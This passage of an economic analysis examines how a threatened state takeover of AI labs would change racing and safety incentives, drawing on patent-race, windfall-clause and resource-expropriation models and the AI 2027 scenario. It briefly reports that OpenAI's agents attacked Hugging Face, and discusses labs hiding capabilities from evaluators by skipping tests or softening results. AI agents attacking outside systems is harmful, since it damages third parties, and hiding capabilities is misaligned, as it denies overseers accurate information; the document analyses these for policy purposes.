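Patent-race models have a similar structure but also include how soon the invention arrives. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms compete for a steady stream of income that only the first inventor will receive, so L is zero. Each firm invests a sum at the start, and a larger sum makes an early breakthrough more likely. In Lee and Wilde's *Market structure and innovation* (1980), firms instead keep spending on research until one of them succeeds. In both models, a smaller reward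 makes each firm invest less, and the invention arrives later on average.

When more firms enter, each firm invests less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. The models therefore make opposite predictions about how much each remaining lab would invest if a state merged some labs but not all of them. The contest formula gives the same direction as Loury's model, since three equal labs would spend about $222 billion each, compared with $187.5 billion for each of four. Total spending would still fall, from $750 billion to $667 billion.

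Reinganum pointed out that in models like these each firm picks a single level of investment, and built a model in which firms plan their spending over time. The simpler models fit a lab that has to order its data centres years in advance, but they fit less well if the lab can wait to see what officials do.

### Why a smaller prize may not make labs more careful

Firms in a race may also take less care, and a smaller prize may not change that. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a voluntary promise by AI firms to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes.

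The analysis builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

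In the model, enmity measures how much a firm dislikes losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as winning. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second firm divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

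The windfall clause helps because the losers also benefit from the winner's donations, if they like the causes. Suppose the winner gives away 30% of its profits, and every firm values the donations as much as winning the money itself. This effectively lowers enmity from 1 to 0.7. The winner's safety level rises to about 0.43, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 57%. If the firms think the donations are worthless, enmity and the chance of disaster don't change.

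The second result matters most for takeovers. If the state takes 30% of the prize and the owners don't value what it does with the money, they have less to gain from winning but also less to lose from a disaster, and the two effects on care cancel out. In this model, care depends on the gap relative to the prize, (W − L)/W, while spending in the contest formula depends on the gap itself, W − L. A state that taxed the winner and kept the money might therefore make labs spend less without making them more careful.

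A merger would do better. With a 50% chance of an equal merger, the winner in the earlier example expects $625 billion and each loser expects $125 billion. Enmity falls to 500/625, or 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 63%. Bova and colleagues do not discuss takeovers, so these last two results come from applying their formula.

They also found that firms are often better off if they all join the clause, especially when the race is dangerous. In their design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up its winnings alone. But a firm with enormous profits might become powerful enough to break its promise. A government could enforce the clause more easily than the labs could, although officials who wanted the money for themselves would have little reason to share it with the losers.

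### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the risk of doom rises.

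In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

Their reasoning suggests that if a takeover made the prize smaller, firms would race more slowly but would not stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm the equivalent of $2,000 billion. A firm that loses the race then expects a loss of $400 billion. A winner that keeps a prize of $1,000 billion expects 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 2,000, a gain of $400 billion, which is $800 billion better than losing the race. If a takeover were certain and left the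 owners with 40% of the prize, the winner would expect a loss of $80 billion, which is still $320 billion better than losing the race.

The owners would now prefer that nobody built AGI, which might change what they ask of governments. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support rules for the whole industry because common limits relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up. Owners who expect to lose most of the prize would have even more reason to support such rules. Expecting a takeover might therefore slow the race partly by making labs more willing to accept industry-wide limits.

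The threat of a takeover could frighten investors and cut off firms' funding. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work. If only a handful of labs were racing, losing funding might therefore make AGI arrive later but be more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public project that competes with private labs and puts safety first. Such a project can improve the outcome, partly by making private rivals more cautious. The private labs keep running and a private winner keeps its prize, so this is not a takeover, but each lab is less likely to win. In the contest formula, adding a public project as strong as each of the four labs would reduce each lab's spending from $187.5 billion to $160 billion.

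### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the prize speeds up the race. In its model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

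A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three labs. If they survive, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize. Gan sets the prize at 3B, half of the labs' total stake of 6B. Finishing early helps a lab win but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Delay gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Gan measures how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the risk before a lab accepted it, and calls this the lab's hurdle. For a racing lab the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

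- 0.25 points come from impatience, since money is worth more sooner.
- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates.
- 7.5 points come from the chance of taking the prize from a rival.

If the labs chose one speed together, only the first part would remain. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

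The 7.5 points are proportional to the prize's share of the total stake. In one variation, Gan cuts that share from half to a quarter. The labs then use only 8.4% of their computing power for capability research, the period lasts about 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%. By comparison, forcing every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety leaves the chance at 53.6%, because the labs respond by racing faster. For a similar reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

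The model doesn't include a government that might take the prize, but the earlier examples can be worked through in it. If there is a 50% chance that the state will take 60% of the prize and leave the labs' other business alone, the expected prize falls from 3B to 2.1B, and its share of the total stake falls from 50% to 41%. A racing lab's hurdle falls to about 6.9%. Gan's figures imply that the labs would then spend about a quarter of their computing power on capability research and finish in about 22 months, with about a 66% chance of catastrophe.

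An even chance of an equal merger has a much larger effect. Each lab then competes for only half the prize, worth 1.5B on average, and expects a third of the other half whether or not it wins. The part of its stake that does not depend on winning rises from B to 1.5B, leaving a quarter of the total contested, which is the variation Gan calculated. The chance of a merger therefore cuts capability research from 50% to 8.4% of computing power, although the owners as a group lose nothing.

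These results depend on what the state takes. If it took the same fraction of the prize and of every lab's other business, the labs would not slow down. They would have less to gain from winning and less to lose from a catastrophe, as in the model Bova and colleagues use. In Gan's model, the only downside of speed is extra danger, because taking computing power from customers does not reduce the labs' final payoff.

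The same would probably be true in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms each choose a speed between a complete pause and an all-out race, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When neither firm leads, they pause if AI is only a little ahead of safety knowledge and race if it is far ahead. A tax on all their profits would reduce their gains from racing and their losses from a disaster by the same fraction.

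Real labs also spend money to go faster, much of it from investors, and a smaller prize would not make chips cheaper. So even a takeover that treated every lab alike should reduce spending somewhat, though it would do less to make the labs careful.

The direction of the effect Gan finds is more reliable than its size. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the contest's sensitivity to speed so that the labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month and the prize accounts for less than one percentage point of it, so shrinking the prize would have less effect. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of the sensitivity makes spending 50% on research a stable choice.

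In the simple contest, rivals speed up when one lab slows down, but in Gan's model they slow down too. If one of the three labs expected to lose its prize and almost stopped capability research, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, labs also race more slowly when there are fewer of them, and two labs would each spend only 11% of their computing power on capability research. A merger of two of the three labs could therefore slow the remaining competition a great deal, while Loury's model would predict that each remaining firm invested more.

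### What companies did when governments threatened their returns

Drug companies provide some of the best evidence that a threat can reduce research even if the government never carries it out. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a health plan that would have set up a council to review the prices of breakthrough drugs and required discounts for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Congress never passed it. Joseph Golec, Shantaram Hegde and John Vernon studied the episode in a 2010 paper, *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation*.

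They first measured how drug companies' share prices reacted to news about the plan. They then found that the companies whose shares fell most tended to spend less on research afterwards than their earlier behaviour would have predicted. By a conservative estimate, the plan reduced research spending by a billion dollars or more.

The American drug industry was spending roughly $13 billion a year on research at the time, so the cut was noticeable but modest. Private insurers were also bargaining harder over drug prices in those years, which may have hurt the same companies and caused part of the cut. Still, the comparison between companies makes it harder to blame a general downturn. The plan threatened only prices, and a plan to take over the companies would presumably have frightened their owners more.

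The drug companies also paid for much of their research out of current profits. Investors in independent AI labs can withdraw faster than a research budget normally falls, although existing orders for computing power might keep the labs spending for some time after their owners become pessimistic.

Wartime secrecy orders are closer to the control the US government has already used on AI. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications. The orders halted the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their work or applying for patents abroad. They were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

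*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, which the economist Daniel Gross first circulated in 2019, compares fields that received many orders under the programme with fields that received few. Companies moved their patenting away from the heavily affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the government lifted the orders. Secrecy also made it harder to sell the inventions and slowed later work that built on them.

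Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company that feared another order might have continued its research without patenting it. Even so, the result suggests that temporary restrictions can have lasting effects. If Anthropic's owners expected more suspensions like the one in June 2026, they might invest less even though the government had taken none of their shares.

The companies in Gross's study could move to other fields, but AI firms differ in how easily they could do so. Google and Meta could put their money into their large businesses outside frontier AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to fall back on. A general fear of takeover might therefore slow the large technology companies more than the independent labs, and leave the race to those labs.

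The behaviour of German inventors after the First World War seems to contradict this evidence. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the US government let American companies use German-owned patents without their owners' consent. In a 2017 paper, *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser compared German patenting in fields where the United States had issued such licences with patenting in other fields. They found that invention rose by about 28% in the affected fields.

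The US government did not choose the fields at random, so the licences may not have caused the whole 28% increase. Baten, Bianchi and Moser argue instead that 28% probably understates the effect, because wartime needs favoured fields where invention would otherwise have been weaker.

The gap between first and second helps explain the result. The licences applied to inventions that German companies had already made, so they reduced what a company could earn from its old patents, which is similar to reducing L. A new invention could still earn a full reward, so companies had more to gain by inventing instead of standing still. American companies that used the old patents also became stronger competitors, which gave the Germans another reason to stay ahead.

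A similar order could speed up AI labs. If the government forced every lab to share its current model, the labs would lose most of their lead, and they might work harder on the next model because only a better one would restore it. But that depends on whether they believe the government would leave the next model alone. German companies could see the American licences as the result of losing a war, and the licences did not affect their sales in Germany. If the state took a lab's current model because it was powerful, the lab would have good reason to expect the state to take a more powerful one too.

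## How the timing of a seizure can hasten work or hold it back

A smaller prize weakens the incentive to win no matter when the state acts. But the timing of a seizure also matters to owners because they can prepare for it. If the state is likely to act on a date that doesn't depend on their lab, they gain by earning money early. If it will act once a lab's models reach a certain level, they may gain by staying below that level or hiding that they have passed it.

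*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that three things decide when a government takes control of a strategic technology: capability thresholds, security incidents, and foreign rivals catching up. The evidence is thin. The main example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute over contract terms and does not clearly fit any of the three. Labs therefore have to guess what would prompt a takeover, and they behave differently depending on their guess.

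### When the lab cannot influence the date

Suppose a lab has nearly finished a model. It can release the model now and earn 70, or spend another year on safety work and earn 100. If the owners see no risk of a seizure, they wait. Now suppose they see a 50% chance that the state will seize the lab during that year and pay them 20% of what they would have earned. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, which is less than 70, so they release the model at once, and the public gets it without the extra safety work.

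The owners' retained share in this example is 60%, and they gain by waiting only if it is above 70%. They would wait if the chance of a seizure fell below 37.5% with compensation still at 20%, or if compensation rose above 40% with the chance of a seizure still at 50%. A believable promise of compensation can therefore allow more time for safety work. This is an argument for generous compensation, though it may also encourage too much investment.

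The example assumes that the state cannot seize any of the 70, but much of the income from a release arrives over months or years. If the owners collect 40 before a seizure could happen and the other 30 afterwards, releasing now is worth 40 + 0.6 × 30 = 58, and they are slightly better off waiting. They gain from hurrying only if they can collect more than 45 of the 70 before a seizure could happen.

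Politics could set the expected date of a seizure. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Owners who feared that the next president would act on such views would have until January 2029 to earn what they could.

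Political pressure partly follows capability. The Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a warning by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that superintelligence was arriving. Wang seemed to be reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim that he had used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. None of this would have changed if a third lab had slowed down, so for any one lab, a political reaction to the whole industry's progress works much like a fixed date.

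A lab has more influence over incidents than over politics, because careless work makes incidents more likely. Suppose releasing the unfinished model brings a 20% chance of an accident so alarming that the state seizes the lab, again paying the owners 20% of its value. Releasing now is then worth 70 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or about 59, which is less than the 60 the owners expect from waiting. So a fairly small risk of provoking a seizure can cancel the incentive to release early that comes from a much larger risk of a political seizure.

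This works only if each lab bears the consequences of its own accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Townhall describes the open letter from lab employees and the White House accord that followed. The accord placed obligations on several companies besides OpenAI, and those companies could not have prevented the incident by being more careful.

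### Why owners pump oil faster

Economists worked out much of the theory by studying oil and other resources that run out. An owner can pump a barrel today and put the money in the bank, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. With interest at 5%, leaving a barrel worth $100 makes sense only if the owner expects to get at least $105 for it next year. A 10% chance that the state will seize the field without payment before then works like a higher interest rate, and raises the price the owner needs to about $117, because 0.9 × 117 is roughly 105.

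Ngo Van Long formalized this argument in 1975. In his model, the state might nationalize the resource at an unknown time. The owner at first extracts faster than an owner with secure property would, and the resource runs out sooner unless the state seizes it first.

Long's result depends on the owner having somewhere safe to put the money, as Kai Konrad, Trond Olsen and Ronnie Schöb pointed out in a 1994 paper subtitled *The Role of Swiss Bank Accounts*. If the state is as likely to seize the owner's other investments as the oil, selling the oil early doesn't protect the owner's wealth. Owners then extract at the efficient speed, but they save less and spend more because the state might take their savings.

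The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has applied the same reasoning to climate policy. He argues that when governments promise increasingly tight restrictions on fossil fuels, owners expect their oil and coal to be worth less in future, so they sell sooner and global warming speeds up. Sinn calls this the green paradox. The Ifo Institute's *The Green Paradox* describes such a policy as "an announced expropriation" and says the owners also move their wealth into Swiss bank accounts.

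The threat does not always make owners hurry. *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) compares the price owners would receive without the policy with the price they would receive under it if they did not change their plans. Owners sell earlier if the gap between the two, discounted for interest, grows over time. They sell later if it shrinks and keep the same timing if it stays constant.

A risk of seizure that shrinks over time may be relevant to AI. A lab that thought officials were at their most nervous now, and would relax once they had better tests, would have a reason to hold a model back. Sinn doubts that a government could design a policy that fades in this way and keep to it, because later governments would change it. He prefers binding worldwide limits on quantities. A common limit on the speed of AI research would likewise restrain labs whatever they believed about a future seizure.

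Some of Sinn's evidence is weak. He notes that Germany has less than 2% of the world's lignite, a soft brown coal, but produces 17% of it, and he attributes this to the owners' fear of the Green Party. Cheap mining and nearby power stations could also explain this output. He acknowledged in 2015 that economists had done very little empirical research on the paradox.

*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) provides stronger, more recent evidence. It studies oil futures (contracts to buy or sell oil at a later date) and the Waxman–Markey bill, a 2009 American climate bill that never became law. It estimates that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%. Over four decades, oil futures also tended to fall when news coverage of climate policy was unusually heavy, and when two court rulings pointed to less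 use of fossil fuels in future.

Other research has found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% worldwide between 2015 and 2019. Both findings can be true, because a company that expects its market to disappear may sell more from its existing wells while drilling fewer new ones.

### Evidence from wells and forests

The economists Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon tested how the risk of losing property affects both kinds of decision. For Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, expropriation includes unexpected taxes, theft and capricious courts as well as outright seizure. Nobody records the risk of these things directly, so they estimated it in three steps:

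1. They collected data on each country's type of government and on events such as revolutions, political assassinations and guerrilla wars.
2. They measured which of these went with low investment across the whole economy, and combined them into an index of how secure ownership was.
3. They compared the index with oil drilling, oil production and changes in forest cover.

Countries with less secure ownership lost more forest, as Long's theory suggests. A difference of one standard deviation in the index went with a difference of about 2.3 percentage points in the change in forest cover over five years, about half the average change.

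For oil, the relationship was reversed. Where ownership was one standard deviation more secure, companies drilled 46% more wells and produced 25% more oil relative to their reserves. Bohn and Deacon attribute the contrast to start-up costs. People can fell trees with little more than labour, but an oil company must pay for exploration, pumps and pipelines before it can sell anything. Owners who fear losing the equipment don't buy it, so the oil stays in the ground. The journal version, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports large, significant effects on both resources.

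These results come mostly from comparing countries, which differ in many ways besides the security of property. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on oil drilling or production. They also had forest data for only two years. The argument about equipment is persuasive, but the 25% and 46% are rough estimates of its importance.

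Bohn and Deacon also looked at 25 countries individually to see how oil production changed with the risk in each one. The relationship was statistically significant in only seven. In four of them, including Mexico and Peru, companies produced less oil relative to reserves when ownership became less secure. In the other three, Iran, Iraq and Oman, they produced more. Ownership in those three was unusually insecure and its security changed a lot, so companies there may have cared more about selling quickly than about equipment for the long term.

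In this theory, the threat of seizure can speed up production or slow it down. When the risk rises, a company uses its existing pumps harder but buys fewer new ones, so production eventually falls. A company therefore has most reason to hurry when the threat is new and its equipment is already in place.

### Which resource AI resembles

An AI lab sells access to finished models, which is like pumping from an existing well, and trains new ones, which is like drilling a new well. Owners who feared a seizure on some unknown date would want to sell more access to their current models and spend less on training the next one. The reduced spending on training matters more to the race, because racing consists mainly of building the next model.

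The cost of that work makes AI much more like oil than timber. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. If AI labs react as oil companies do, owners who have feared a seizure for years will have built less.

About 80% of Anthropic's commitment is reportedly non-cancellable, so a fear of seizure that arises after signing may not stop the work. Suppose a training project will cost 60 and produce a model worth 100, and the owners expect a seizure to leave them half of the value. If they expect this from the start, they won't spend 60 to get 50. But if they begin to fear a seizure only after signing contracts for 48 of the 60, they will owe the 48 whether or not they finish. They will carry on, because finishing costs only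 12 more and gets them 50. They will also want to finish sooner, before the state can act.

The effect of a threatened takeover on a lab therefore depends on when its owners start to take the threat seriously. A lab that already expected a takeover when it ordered its data centres would order fewer, but one that came to expect it only afterwards would have little to gain by slowing down and might speed up. The Common Dreams piece similarly argues that Anthropic's commitments give it a strong incentive against any pause.

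Labs facing a takeover have less reason than oil companies to rush out sales for cash, because many of them have nowhere to keep the money out of the state's reach. An independent lab that earns more by releasing a model early normally spends the money on computing power and staff for the next one, and the state could take that too. Google and Meta could put the income into their other businesses, so they would have a stronger motive to sell early if a takeover looked likely. Shareholders in an independent lab can protect themselves by selling their shares, which does not require the lab to release anything.

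An owner can leave oil in the ground for ten years, but a finished AI model can lose value within months if a rival overtakes it. Labs therefore already have a strong reason to release quickly, and the fear of a seizure adds to it. In the first example, if competition reduced the value of waiting from 100 to 65, the lab would release at once even with no risk of a seizure.

A Townhall opinion column cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power for inference, meaning running finished models for users. If labs were trying to cash in before a seizure, that share ought to be higher, so they don't appear to be doing so. But this is a single estimate, and labs may be spending on research simply because they expect it to be profitable.

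### When a capability level brings the state in

Suppose the state will leave a lab alone unless its models cross a recognised threshold, such as the ability to design biological weapons or do AI research unaided. A lab that stays below the threshold earns a certain 50. A lab that crosses it could earn 100, but there is a 60% chance that the state will seize it and pay only 10% of that amount. Crossing is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 on average, which is less than 50, so the lab stays below the threshold.

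Compensation has the opposite effect here from when the date is fixed. If the state paid 20% instead of 10%, crossing would be worth 52 and the lab would go ahead. Low compensation makes owners hurry if they expect a seizure regardless of what they do, and makes them hold back if only their own progress would cause it. A government that announced low compensation without saying what would trigger a seizure might therefore make owners hurry rather than hold back.

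The lab also has to believe that its rivals will stop. Suppose instead that the state would seize every lab as soon as any one of them crossed the line, and that a rival is about to cross. Staying below the line now carries the same 60% chance of seizure, so it is worth only 23 instead of 50. Crossing is still worth 46, so the lab crosses. Restraint therefore depends on the state seizing only the lab that crossed, or on rules that hold all the labs back.

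Even a line that works may not slow the race towards it. Labs would have almost as much reason as before to get close first, and several might end up just below the line, each able to cross quickly if another did. The line would give governments some time, but less than a slower race would.

The closest parallel in the literature on resources is a threat of seizure that depends on profit. *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Engel and Fischer, 2008) models a government that hires a foreign firm to extract a resource. The firm has to invest before it knows what price the resource will fetch, and the government may be tempted to expropriate it if profits turn out to be high. Expropriation is therefore most likely in the cases that made the investment worthwhile.

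The same problem would affect a lab long before it reached the line. Suppose an attempt to build a model costs 30 and has a 50% chance of producing one good enough to cross the line. A success would earn 100 and a failure nothing. With no risk of a seizure, the attempt is worth 50 on average, so investors will fund it. If the lab would have to stop at the line and earn only 50, the attempt is worth 25 on average, and investors won't fund it because that is less than it costs.

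### What officials can see

A lab can stay below a capability threshold only if it knows where the threshold is, and the state can enforce one only if it can tell which labs have crossed it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI, argues that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. Nor can anyone know what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Officials can see large data centres, but their size is only a rough guide to the abilities of the models inside.

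That gives a lab the option of crossing the line and hiding the model. Suppose a hidden model is worth 80 instead of 100, because the lab can use it for its own research but can't sell it openly. If officials have a 50% chance of finding out, and a 60% chance of seizing the lab if they do, the risk of a seizure is 30%. With 10% compensation, hiding is worth 80 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9), or about 58, which is more than the 50 from stopping short. If officials had a 90% chance of finding out, hiding would be worth about 41, and the lab would stop short. The two options are worth the same when the chance of detection is about 70%.

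Hiding a model's capabilities would be especially dangerous if the lab used the model to speed up its own research. The race would continue, but outside testers would know less about it. A lab could hide capabilities without lying, by declining to run a test that might show the model had crossed the line or by describing a borderline result in the most reassuring way.

The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 came within days of a public release. If labs conclude that releasing a model prompts government action, they have a reason to keep their best models private for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most capable labs, already have strong unreleased systems, which Townhall notes have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. But those results became public, and a lab that wants customers, investors and recruits has good reasons to advertise its progress.

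Large secrets are also hard to keep when staff disagree with the policy. More than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed the letter calling on the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. Some of them would presumably report a dangerous model their employer was hiding. Accidents can also expose a model's abilities, as the Hugging Face attack did.

The White House accord should make it harder for labs to hide models. Townhall says it puts third-party evaluators inside the labs, and suggests they could also check a rule requiring developers to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users. Evaluators could verify this rule more easily than one about capability, because they can count computing hours. But the accord is voluntary, and a lab determined to hide a model could restrict what evaluators see.

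Better government information about AI capabilities has mixed effects on racing. Officials who can see capabilities clearly can enforce a limit on them, which encourages labs to stay below it. But a lab that sees officials taking more interest in its work may conclude that a seizure is coming whatever it does, and hurry to earn what it can before then. Better information is more likely to slow the labs if the government also says in advance what level of capability would make it act.

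Rushing out a release is also a poor way to escape officials who are watching. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw Fable 5 before earning much from it. Early income protects the owners only if officials are slow to act, as Aschenbrenner expects, or if the model does not worry them.

### Growing until a seizure costs too much

Owners might instead race harder to make their lab so large or so useful that no government would dare to take it. For example, if a lab growing at its normal pace faces a 50% chance of seizure with 20% compensation, a prize of 100 has an expected value of 60. If spending an extra 15 on faster growth cut the chance of seizure to 10%, the expected value would rise to 92, or 77 after the extra spending, so the lab would speed up.

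There is some support for the idea that a lab's size protects it from takeover. *Soft Nationalization* argues that more than $1 trillion of private funding is one reason a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic. A takeover that disrupted a lab's models would also harm the customers and government agencies that depend on them. Wide international shareholding, which Bostrom recommends, could further discourage a takeover.

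But growth can also make a lab more worth taking. If the extra spending raised the chance of seizure to 70%, the prize would be worth 44, or 29 after subtracting the spending, and the lab would have done much better to grow slowly. Research on resource-producing countries has found that higher production raises the risk of expropriation. The same may happen in AI, especially because the case for a takeover is that the models have become too powerful to leave in private hands. A lab that grows by selling ordinary office software is probably less likely to be seized than one that grows by building the first system that can hack a foreign military.

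Size also protects owners less against controls that are easy for the government to impose. Anthropic was already one of the most valuable private companies in the world when a letter from the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its best models. If the government can get most of what it wants without owning the labs, as *Soft Nationalization* argues, a very large lab might avoid nationalization and still lose control over its releases.

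The lab also cannot hide this strategy, since it depends on customers, investors and politicians knowing how important the lab is. Officials can see the growth and act before it is complete. *The Closing Window* argues that governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI at all, because the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, researchers keep publishing more efficient ways to train models across scattered computers, and nobody could verify that a dangerous model had been deleted. The paper is about restraining AI in general, not about seizing a particular company, but an official who accepted its argument would want to act early. A lab that expected this would hurry to grow before officials moved, and its faster growth would make them think they had less time.

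## How being chosen by the state can make first place worth more

A government that takes control of AGI still needs someone to build it, and it may choose one firm and shut the others out. The winner would earn a little less than in an open market, but the losers would earn almost nothing. Firms that expect this have more reason to finish first than firms that expect the government to stay away.

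In the contest formula, each of four equal firms spends three-sixteenths of W − L, the gap between the value of first and second place. The figures in this example are invented and in billions of dollars. If there were no takeover, the winner would gain 1,000 and each other firm 200, because the losers could still sell good models. The gap would be 800, and each firm would spend 150. If the government instead took a tenth of the winner's prize and banned everyone else from building AGI, the winner would get 900, the others would get nothing, and each firm would spend 168.75. If the government merged the four firms on equal terms and the merged company was worth the same 1,600 in total, no firm would spend anything to beat the others.

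| What owners expect (invented figures, $ billion) | Winner gets | Each other firm gets | Each firm spends | Each firm's average gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| The government backs the winner alone | 900 | 0 | 168.75 | 56.25 |
| A merger in equal shares | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Selection leaves owners worse off wherever they finish, but it speeds up the race by an eighth because the government takes 200 from each loser and only 100 from the winner. Looking only at the retained share, which is 90%, would wrongly imply a slightly slower race.

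The effect depends on how well the losers would have done in an open market. If they would have got nothing, shutting them out can't widen the gap between winning and losing, and the race slows because the government takes a tenth of the winner's prize. If they would have got 600 each, then without a takeover the gap is only 400 and each firm spends 75, so selection more than doubles spending. The close competition of early 2026 looks more like a market in which the losers would do well.

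Firms may want to spend more but be unable to. With selection, a firm has a one in four chance of getting 900, so its expected value is 225 before it pays for the race. To raise 168.75 by selling shares, its founders would have to sell 75% of the company. Without a takeover, the firm is worth 400, and they would have to sell only 37.5% to raise 150. Selection might therefore speed up firms such as Google that can pay out of profits, while independent labs run short of money.

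### Plans that back one firm

The clearest case comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025. An American company called OpenBrain leads the race, and by August 2027 AI systems do most of its research. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, if America's lead comes under threat, to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and cut the trailing American companies' combined share from 50% to 20%.

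This is only a contingency plan, and the White House has not used it by October 2027, when the story splits into two endings. But if firms knew of such a plan, they would badly want to be in the lead when the government acted. The leader would end up with two and a half times its previous computing power, and the others would lose three-fifths of theirs. Their owners could probably claim only the market price of the data centres.

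Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in a note that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies' chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might buy them off by bringing them in. This would also weaken the incentive to race. In the example, paying each loser 25 out of the winner's 900 would cut the winner's reward to 825 and the gap to 800, the same as without a takeover. Sharing a twelfth of the winner's reward among the losers would therefore cancel the whole speed-up.

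In the story, the leader also benefits from official favour long before any data centres change hands. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the president is almost the only person who can stop it, and because he can help. Kokotajlo and Lifland list less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps steps to slow competitors. In July 2027 the trailing companies ask for rules to hold OpenBrain back, but they are too late because the president already supports OpenBrain. A firm that found this plausible would aim to be ahead when officials start paying close attention, which could be well before anyone reaches AGI.

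OpenBrain's clear lead makes the government's choice easy. But by the start of 2026, several real companies were competing for first place, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a race in which two strong rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. In a race that close, a government plan to back the leader would make a one-month lead enormously valuable. The plan would also be harder to carry out, because officials would struggle to tell which company was ahead.

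Bostrom discusses a legal way to back one firm. The US government could make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence, and license only the officially sanctioned corporation. It could also press other countries to ban competing projects. Bostrom offers this option to people who believe AGI is so dangerous that the leader needs to be far enough ahead to pause, but he does not recommend it outright. He is equally open to an arrangement close to the present one, with many companies and no government effort to hold back the leader's rivals.

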